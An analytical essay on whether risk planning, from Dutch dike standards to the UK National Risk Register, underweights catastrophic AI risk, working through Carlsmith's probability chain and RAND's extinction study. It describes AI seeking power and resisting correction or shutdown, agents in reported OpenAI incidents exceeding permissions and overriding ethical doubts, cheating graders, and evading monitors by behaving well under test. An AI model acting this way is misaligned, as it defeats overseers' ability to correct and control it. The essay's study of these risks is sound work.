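# Whether standard risk planning neglects low-probability catastrophic risks from advanced AI

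## The question and the terms it needs

Risk planning means deciding in advance which dangers to prepare for, and how much. Governments plan for floods, pandemics and power failures, and companies plan for fires, fraud and faulty products. Most of these have happened many times, so planners can draw on past cases. They have no past cases of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, which here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, including systems that nobody has built yet. Some researchers think such systems could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Others think these scenarios are too speculative to guide policy. Ordinary planning methods may therefore give the danger too little weight, or they may rightly give it little weight because the evidence is weak.

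When its scientific panel on AI issued a preliminary report in July, the United Nations (2026) described governments as making consequential decisions about AI under great uncertainty. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

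### The planning sequence, with a flood as the example

Risk planning usually involves five steps. Planners select scenarios, rate the likelihood of each, put a value on the harm, choose a response, and then fund it and carry it out. Dutch flood protection includes all five.

In 1953 a flood in the southwest of the Netherlands killed more than 1,800 people and caused damage equal to 10 percent of the country's GDP, according to *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*. The government appointed a Delta Committee to recommend flood protection. The committee's scenario was a sea level well above the 3.85 metres reached in 1953. It used flood records to estimate the chance of that level at 1 in 10,000 a year, according to the Dutch research agency PBL. It then valued the losses, including deaths, and compared them with the cost of stronger defences.

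The committee turned to D. van Dantzig for help with the choice. He balanced the cost of a slightly higher dike against the flood damage that the extra height would prevent. Raising a dike is worthwhile until the two are equal. By his calculation, the yearly flood probability in central Holland should be below 8 in a million. The committee instead advised 1 in 10,000, about twelve times looser, citing large uncertainties in the calculation, the extra strength it expected dikes to have, and the likelihood that a real flood would do less than the maximum damage. Legal standards followed in 1958. By the early 2010s, the Dutch government and regional water boards were spending about 1.5 billion euros a year on some 3,500 kilometres of primary dikes and 250 kilometres of dunes.

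Each step depends on the one before. If nobody selects a scenario, nobody estimates its probability, and without a probability the calculation gives no reason to spend anything. The people who decide on budgets may therefore never hear of a danger that was left out at an early step.

### Catastrophic risk and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and there is no agreed size at which it begins. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The U.S. Code uses a separate term, "catastrophic incident", for disasters on a national scale. These are natural or man-made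 disasters that cause extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption to things such as infrastructure, the economy or government.

None of these definitions contains a number. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) notes that researchers often set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of 10 percent of the world's population. That would be about 800 million people today. The assessment made under the Act by RAND, a US research organisation, cites a threshold of 25 percent, or 2 billion people, for health catastrophes (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). An event could meet one threshold but not the other.

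Philosophers use "existential risk" more broadly than Congress did. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies it to anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In the others, humanity never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably flawed way, or reaches it and is later ruined. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that the concept extends beyond extinction because other outcomes, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, could be about as bad even though people survive.

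Applying both sets of definitions to a few outcomes shows how far they diverge.

| Outcome | Existential under the Act | Existential for Bostrom | Globally catastrophic under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans die and no intelligent life succeeds them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All humans die, but AI systems go on to build a flourishing civilisation | Yes | Arguably not | Yes |
| People survive under AI systems that permanently deny them a good future | No | Yes | Yes |
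| A war kills most people, and civilisation later recovers fully | No | No | Yes |
| Technology stalls for good while people live well | No | Yes | Probably not |

Cremer and Kemp object to the last row. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would death in a nuclear war. They argue that the definition depends on one contested view of what the future is for, and that researchers should study extinction separately from the ethics of good and bad futures. They also point out that the press has repeatedly reported an estimate of existential catastrophe as an estimate of extinction.

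The distinction matters a great deal for AI because many of the scenarios involve loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Loss of control need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates mass death, the collapse of states, the destruction of technological civilisation, extinction and permanent loss of human control, since a mechanism that explains one may not explain another. The term "loss of control" has no settled meaning, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) did not find adequate support for a common definition in the AI literature or other safety-critical industries. It does not estimate how likely loss of control is.

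### Expected value and the tail

To compare a frequent small harm with a rare large one, planners commonly use expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With invented numbers for two hazards:

Flood: 1/100 a year × 2,000 deaths = 20 expected deaths a year  
Global catastrophe: 1/1,000,000 a year × 8,000,000,000 deaths = 8,000 expected deaths a year

The global catastrophe causes 400 times as many expected deaths as the flood, although it would almost certainly not happen in anyone's lifetime. But if its probability is one in a billion rather than one in a million, it causes only 8 expected deaths a year, fewer than the flood. Nobody could tell these two probabilities apart by watching events for a century.

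Governments routinely use this tool. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rates natural hazards by multiplying the people and property exposed, the hazard's yearly frequency and the share lost in past events, according to its *Expected Annual Loss*. FEMA's *Riverine Flooding* bases the frequency of river floods on 24 years of recorded events. Applied mechanically to something that has never happened, this method would give a frequency of zero and so an expected loss of zero.

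Tail risk is the unlikely, most severe end of the range of possible outcomes. Climate change is the best-studied example. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, cites projections by the UN's climate panel in which warming far exceeds the expected range. The panel calls these outcomes extremely unlikely but possible, and Farber sees a growing consensus among economists that catastrophic outcomes should heavily influence the price of carbon. A plan built around the most likely outcome can work well in almost every year and still neglect the outcomes that account for most of the expected harm. For AI, the middle of the range includes fraud, system failures and lost jobs, while the tail includes extinction and permanent loss of control, at least for those who think them unlikely.

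### Measurable risk and deep uncertainty

Calculating an expected value requires a probability, and some probabilities rest on much better evidence than others. The CEVE 421/521 course notes *Deep Uncertainty* describe storm surge as a case where long records support a well-established model. Probabilities with weaker support, such as those for future sea-level rise, draw on expert judgement. The notes place the long-term effect of AI on society and the economy at the far end of this range, as a case of deep uncertainty.

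Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model that connects actions to results, or the list of outcomes to consider. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions, uses a similar definition. Its definition and the one in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also include disagreement about how much each outcome matters. An AI catastrophe arguably meets every condition. Experts dispute how capable future systems will be, whether those systems would act against people, and what would follow if they did. Farber lists "runaway AI" among dangers whose likelihood is hard to quantify because they are unprecedented.

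The line between measurable risk and deep uncertainty is not sharp, and even flood risk is not fully measurable. The Rhine and the Meuse ran very high in 1993 and 1995, and in 1995 the Dutch authorities evacuated more than 250,000 people. Planners concluded that extreme flows were more frequent than they had believed and that they had to revise the probability distribution for the Rhine. They could do so because new observations kept arriving. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, useful observations have to come from something other than the event itself.

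### Neglect as a test

A charge of neglect is of little use unless some finding could refute it. We can define neglect as giving a risk less weight than the planner's own stated rule, or a well-defended alternative rule, would give it. By this definition, planners who consider an AI catastrophe, apply a sound rule correctly and decide to spend nothing have not neglected it. The definition includes the alternative rule because a planner's own rule may be poor. For example, an agency that counted only events in its records would give an unprecedented danger no weight, even though it was following its own rule.

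Dutch flood planning has both failed and passed this test. A cost-benefit study in 2005 indicated that legal protection was probably too low, perhaps far too low, for half of the protected areas along the rivers, which was neglect by the planners' own method. Since 1953 the population had almost doubled and the economy had grown fivefold, but the standards had barely changed. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended protection at least ten times stronger across the country, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* supported higher legal standards in only three regions, saving about 7.8 billion euros compared with the committee's recommendation, so the charge of neglect did not hold for most of the country.

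The first committee accepted a looser standard than its calculation called for, and that decision is harder to judge. Spare strength in the dikes would be one reason for a looser standard, and engineers can check for it. Uncertainty about the calculation is a weaker reason, since it could as easily justify a stricter standard.

The 2022 Act requires a report at least every ten years with a comprehensive list of potential catastrophic or existential threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". The U.S. Code includes threats from emerging technologies among its examples. Leaving AI off the list because catastrophe seemed improbable would therefore break the rule. The report could list AI without giving a probability and not necessarily break it, because the Act requires separate estimates for particular threats only where these are "reasonably feasible and credible". The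 Act also requires an explanation of whatever limits the assessment.

Neglect can take three forms, and each needs a different remedy.

- Leaving a risk out. FEMA's National Risk Index covers 18 natural hazards. Some state plans also deal with dam and levee failure, but FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the data needed to calculate expected losses from such man-made hazards are not available nationally. This may be a reasonable limit for one index. It becomes neglect if officials then treat the index as a full list of what could go wrong, because a gap in the data does not make a dam any safer.
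- Rating a risk too low. The old estimates of extreme flow on the Rhine are an example. The hazard was on the list and had a number, and the number was wrong.
- Rating a risk properly and then not acting. Dutch policy is that by 2050 nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly chance of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000. Most primary defences do not yet meet the standards, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*. The upgrade may involve about 2,000 kilometres of dike, of which 219 were finished or declared safe in roughly the first decade. Plans for 2025 to 2036 cover another 887 kilometres, which would require more than three times the earlier pace. With the deadline still far off, the backlog alone does not prove neglect, but a failure to speed up would.

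### Why "low-probability" is itself disputed

Whether an AI catastrophe is a low-probability risk is itself disputed. Part of the disagreement is only about the time period a probability covers. A danger with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each year has a probability of about 9.5 percent over a century, if the yearly chance stays constant. An estimate also means little unless its author specifies whether it refers to extinction, existential catastrophe in the wider sense, or a catastrophe above some number of deaths.

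Most of the disagreement is about substance. Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood, nature and timing of this risk remain uncertain. Some specialists do not consider existential risk low. Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 percent this century, from all causes, fairly typical among those who had studied the matter, though he conceded that they rest heavily on subjective judgement.

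Bostrom also gives a reason to distrust very small numbers. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The analysis may contain a mistake, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster, if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster, if flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is, the risk from a flawed analysis alone is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate. This argument works well against claims of near-certain safety. It does much less to establish how large the risk is, because the 1 in 100 is also a guess, and a flawed analysis can also produce a high estimate. Cremer and Kemp raise a related concern when they ask whether risks based on speculation, thought experiments or naive extrapolation from technological trends deserve serious treatment.

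People can easily mistake an unknown probability for a low one. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell whether the lion is there has a reason to stay out, even without knowing the odds. It is also a mistake to treat a lack of assurance as evidence of high risk. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reports the panel's warning that there is no guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That warning would be true whether the probability of such harm were 30 percent or 1 in 10,000.

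### The main positions

Some critics argue that standard planning leaves out low-probability catastrophes by design, because methods based on past records and plausible scenarios exclude anything without precedent. Sceptics argue that an AI catastrophe is too speculative to plan for and that planners should focus on harms with better evidence. Others deny that the probability is low, in which case ordinary methods, properly applied, would already rank AI among the most serious dangers. A fourth group holds that no probability estimate can be trusted here, so planners must change their methods and look for policies that work tolerably well across a wide range of estimates.

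## The argument that advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe

All of these positions respond to the argument that AI could exceed human ability while having goals its developers did not intend. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gain resources and resist correction, and if it succeeded, people could not undo the result. Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), and later writers have restated it with very different degrees of confidence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development. MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response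 in the near term.

### From superhuman ability to loss of control

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can often add computing power just by connecting more chips. The AI system AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a system can practise against itself without limit, which few tasks in science or politics allow.

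Carlsmith's version of the argument requires AI systems less capable than superintelligence. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they accurately model how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith considers the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species, only suggestive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also didn't steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI.

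A highly capable AI would do no harm if it had the right goals. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be humane. Carlsmith points out that high intelligence could still have a strong tendency to accompany certain goals in practice. The case for expecting bad goals therefore rests mainly on how developers train AI. They reward behaviour and cannot directly set or inspect the resulting goals.

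*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses small experiments to illustrate two ways training can go wrong. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, a system may learn a goal that matches the right one only during training. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but once keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

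Thorstad thinks such examples prove little about advanced AI, because many of them involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving every living person tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI gives such evidence little weight, because a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. They disagree about whether a system that knows what people want will reliably act on it.

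The next step in the argument is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal. A system that pursues a goal effectively therefore has a reason to seek them and to avoid being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct or hostility to people. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. MIRI argues that such a system would also have a reason to resist correction, because letting people change its goal would make it less likely to achieve its current one.

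Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that catastrophe follows. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to value people so little that it would accept their permanent disempowerment to achieve its goal. This is a strong objection to the claim that dangerous power-seeking follows merely from having goals, but it leaves open how likely developers are to build a system that gives people too little weight. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the power-seeking argument as one that holds "under certain assumptions".

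Finally, the damage has to be permanent, which could happen if the systems that caused it could also stop people from repairing it. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that removing it would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. MIRI emphasises that developers now improve AI by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. But some problems may appear only in systems powerful enough to be dangerous, and developers would have to solve these on the first critical try.

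### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. All six premises refer to the period before 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
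| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. When he put low and high values into the same chain, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

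Some critics think that splitting the argument into many premises makes the estimated risk too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but calls that number much too low. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that the premises list what must go wrong, when one could equally list what must go right. If survival requires five conditions, each 90 percent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance of disaster. People may also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 90 percent will give at most 53 percent to an argument with six premises and 28 percent to one with twelve, however good the argument is.

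Carlsmith recognised this problem and restated his argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The result was again about 5 percent. This is a weak check, because he already knew the first result and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

A better check comes from superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, who rated the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises* reports that they gave the last three premises probabilities of 25, 5 and 40 percent. Even if every earlier premise were certain, these would multiply to only 0.5 percent, yet the same forecasters gave the whole argument 1 percent. Group figures need not multiply exactly, but the gap suggests that splitting the argument into premises did lower the estimate. The forecasters' overall estimate was also low, so the gap does not suggest that the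 true figure is anywhere near MIRI's.

The opposite complaint is that vivid stories push probability estimates up. Each added detail makes a story less probable but easier to picture, and people tend to overestimate the probability of what they can picture. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. His scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of this type are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI. Splitting the story into premises partly helps, because forecasters must then estimate a probability for each one.

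Both biases are probably real, but we can't tell from either how far to correct the estimate. Most of the range from 1 to 40 percent comes from disagreement about the premises themselves, which restructuring the argument can't resolve.

### Losing control without a single event

Under this argument, people could lose control gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. Suppose that companies, banks and ministries hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster and cheaper than staff. Each step makes sense for the organisation that takes it, and those that hold back fall behind. After some years, few people understand the decisions well enough to challenge them. The systems also run too much of the economy for anyone to switch them off, so the people still working in these institutions can no longer change course.

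Parts of Carlsmith's report support this version. A system with unintended goals could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services. Safer methods may cost more or perform worse, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage unless they coordinate with the others. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly is not yet worth the risk of detection.

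Slow change also gives people time to respond. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

The early stages of the gradual version are easy to believe because they require neither a sudden jump in ability nor a hidden plan. The claim that the loss of control would be permanent is weaker, since institutions may regain control as long as people keep the means to act. The gradual version is also hard to plan for, because planners usually prepare for events and it includes no event that would trigger a response.

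### How hard extinction would be to bring about

Killing every human would be very difficult even for a hostile system. In 2025 a team at RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

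- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads.
- A pandemic that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
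- Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction. Large-scale production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could.

The hypothesis did not fully hold. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, the researchers called the greenhouse-gas scenario a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would add to it. They also could not rule out the pandemic scenario as an extinction threat.

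In every scenario, AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding it, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he also considers it plausible that someone could create AI with all four of these features, perhaps unintentionally.

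The study makes rapid extinction look much harder than many accounts suggest, which counts against MIRI's confidence. It counts less against Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires only that people permanently lose power. He also argues that AI could harm people as a means to another end, such as gaining resources they compete for, so it might not need extinction as an objective. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that AI would have no deadline for causing extinction once people had lost control. This assumes that the loss of control would last, which is also in dispute.

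### Whether AI would improve itself out of reach

MIRI expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence because AI could speed up its own development. Harris, in *Summary*, describes a loop in which each improvement a system makes to itself leaves it better equipped to make the next. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the prediction rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported.

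Invented numbers show how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a system's ability by 10 points.

Each round gains half as much as the one before: 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20  
Each round gains 1.5 times as much as the one before: 10 + 15 + 22.5 + … exceeds 1,100 after ten rounds

Both cases involve a loop, but only the second produces an explosion. Gains could shrink if each advance required more computing power, data or slow physical experiments, which Carlsmith lists among the things a system may need in order to improve.

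Recent evidence is mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and people still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

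If Thorstad is right, people would have longer to notice and correct problems, which would weaken the case that the first failure is likely to be final. It would not rule out a gradual loss of control, which can happen at any pace of AI progress.

### AI as an amplifier of existing threats

Another view is that AI matters mainly because it makes familiar dangers worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* says AI is changing how global risks emerge, spread and interact as it begins to affect biological research, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decision-making. A person or state can supply the harmful intent, so this view doesn't depend on AI developing dangerous goals of its own. An essay in Noema goes further and calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because that scenario depends on dubious assumptions and faces many physical limits.

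This view is practical because planners already have methods and budgets for pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear crises, and can ask how much AI raises each danger. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, which would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits, but supports AI safety research.

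However, protection against particular weapons would do little to prevent a loss of control that came through economic dependence. A planner who treated AI only as an amplifier would leave that scenario out, and would need a separate reason for doing so.

### Which premises the evidence of 2026 bears on

The evidence is strongest for the premises about AI's abilities and companies' incentives. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. Altman has a commercial interest in these models, but test results also show rapid gains. The leading models scored under 1 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra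 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Companies also have a clear incentive to build systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because they compete to sell them.

Anyone who now regards both premises as certain can set them to 100 percent. Carlsmith's other 2021 figures then give:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 10 percent

Rapid progress on its own therefore roughly doubles his original estimate. Anything beyond that has to come from evidence about how the systems behave.

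Some of that evidence comes from OpenAI, which had published 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that every case involved a model that failed to follow instructions or took actions its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. In some cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether a step was ethical or permitted, but the model took the step anyway. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of such activity by September 26.

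These cases matter to the dispute between Thorstad and MIRI because they show that a language model can raise a moral objection and still override it. Moral understanding is therefore a weaker safeguard than Thorstad's cancer example implies. The cause may be the same as in the tomato problem, though in a far more capable system. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks automated grading had probably rewarded successful cheating, since a scoring program that misses the cheating still gives credit for the result.

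The cases do not show an AI system trying to gain lasting power over people. In several, a model overstepped its permissions to finish its assigned task. The cases also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because their number depends on how hard the company looked and does not show how many tasks its agents completed properly.

The premises about scale and permanence remain untested. Nobody has seen unauthorised behaviour by AI cause more than $1 trillion in damage, let alone disempower humanity, and nobody knows whether people could reverse a serious loss of control. OpenAI has changed its security, grading and monitoring in response to the incidents. Carlsmith expected this kind of correction, but its success against today's systems is limited evidence that it would work against much stronger ones.

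### Why this scenario is hard to plan for

An AI catastrophe has no precedent, and as Axios notes, there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction. Smaller incidents can help planners estimate the risk, as unusual river flows helped Dutch planners revise their estimates for the Rhine. But this works only if small and catastrophic failures have similar causes, and MIRI thinks many of the most important problems will not appear in weaker systems.

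Planners may also get no second attempt. The Dutch rebuilt their defences after the 1953 flood and applied what they had learned, but nobody could do the same after extinction or a permanent loss of control. This is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. It also makes precautions hard to evaluate, because if no catastrophe happens, planners may never learn whether their measures prevented it.

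A capable AI system might also defeat efforts to contain it by hiding its activity, behaving well during tests or interfering with monitoring tools. Carlsmith compares AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. Detection is already slow. Most of OpenAI's 19 incidents happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

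An active opponent also changes how planners should combine safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a system that gets past one safeguard has a 50% chance of getting past the other, both fail 1 time in 200, which is fifty times as often.

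## How national risk registers select and rank risks

A risk register is a government's official list of the dangers it prepares for, each rated by likelihood and impact. Planners complete the first three planning steps, from selecting scenarios to valuing the harm, when they draw up the register, and they can leave out a possible AI catastrophe at any of these steps.

The United Kingdom publishes both its register and much of its method. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and is the public version of a classified assessment. It has 95 entries, from river floods and power cuts to an attack on a NATO ally, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each entry belongs to a department or other public body, which rates its likelihood and impact. Experts from industry, charities and universities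 then challenge the ratings.

### The reasonable worst-case scenario

Officials rate each risk using a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, they imagine two weeks of flooding in a large urban area that loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. These scenarios are meant for planning rather than forecasting, so that hospitals, councils and utilities can prepare for something demanding without having to prepare for everything imaginable.

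The exclusion applies to extreme versions of a risk, and an unlikely risk can still get an entry. For example, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) put the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory in its lowest likelihood band, below 0.2 percent.

The exclusion does cut the tail off every risk that is listed, and the tail can contain most of the expected harm. Suppose that one hazard has three versions, with invented numbers:

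Moderate: 10% × 100 deaths = 10 expected deaths  
Severe: 1% × 5,000 deaths = 50 expected deaths  
Extreme: 0.01% × 10,000,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths

A planner who discards the extreme version as too unlikely keeps 60 of the 1,060 expected deaths, or about 6 percent.

Whether a register covers an AI risk depends largely on how officials separate one risk from another. The rule excludes loss of control if they treat it as an extreme version of a cyber attack. If they treat it as a separate risk, they have to describe a plausible worst case and rate that case, however unlikely it is.

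The published method gives no numerical cut-off for "highly unlikely". The yardstick that British officials use for intelligence assessments defines the term as a 5 to 25 percent chance, a band the 2026 guide labels "High". Officials can't be using that definition when they exclude extreme scenarios, because most of the scenarios they keep have a chance below 25 percent. They exclude scenarios by judgement, and outsiders cannot check how they would judge a danger without precedent.

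### Likelihood over two or five years

The likelihood rating is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious risks such as terrorism because those threats can change much more quickly. Officials then convert the percentage into a score. The examples below come from the 2025 edition.

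| Score | Chance within the period | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Rail accident |
| 3 | 1–5% | Public disorder |
| 4 | 5–25% | Failure of a major adult social care provider |
| 5 | Above 25% | Terrorism related to Northern Ireland |

Departments assess accidents and natural hazards using data, models and expert analysis. They assess malicious risks by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. Neither method suits an AI system that escapes human control, because there is no record of past cases to model, and whether such a system would have anything like hostile intent is one of the main points in dispute.

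The short periods also matter, because people who estimate the risk from AI usually think in decades. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5 percent covers the period to 2070. If that chance is spread evenly over 49 years, the chance in any five of them is:

1 − 0.95^(5/49) ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5 percent

The same conversion works for the other estimates that cover his argument.

| Estimate for the period to 2070 | Chance in five years | Score |
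|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 1% | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Carlsmith in 2021, 5% | About 0.5% | 2 |
| Carlsmith in 2022, at least 10% | At least 1.1% | 3 |

Carlsmith's original estimate would make an AI catastrophe about as likely in the next five years as the rail accident in the register. Even the superforecasters' estimate would put it in a likelihood band that has several entries. None of these estimates is low enough to explain why the register has no such scenario.

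Hardly anyone thinks the danger from advanced AI is spread evenly over time. If most of it lies in the 2040s, a five-year assessment made in 2026 should produce a lower probability than an even spread would imply, and officials would see the rating rise only as the danger approached. That is acceptable for ambulances and stockpiles, which a government can build up within a few years, but it works badly for safety research or an international agreement, which could take longer than the assessment period to produce results.

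### What the top of the impact scale hides

Officials score impact from 1 to 5. They consider human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment, and combine the results into one number. In the 2025 edition, the UK government gave these example thresholds for deaths:

| Impact score | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 9–40 |
| 3 | 41–200 |
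| 4 | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | More than 1,000 |

The 2026 guide keeps the five levels and describes the highest in words, as large numbers of casualties and deaths and high economic costs. There is no level above it. Consider two invented hazards in a country of 69 million people:

Everyone dies: 0.1% × 69,000,000 deaths = 69,000 expected deaths  
A major disaster: 3% × 2,000 deaths = 60 expected deaths

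A major disaster and the death of the whole population can both score 5 for impact. The major disaster scores 3 for likelihood and the death of the whole population scores 1, so the major disaster ranks higher, although its expected death toll is less than a thousandth as large.

Up to 1,000 deaths, the upper limit of each level is about five times that of the level before. If the scale continued this way, the death of everyone in the country would be level 11.

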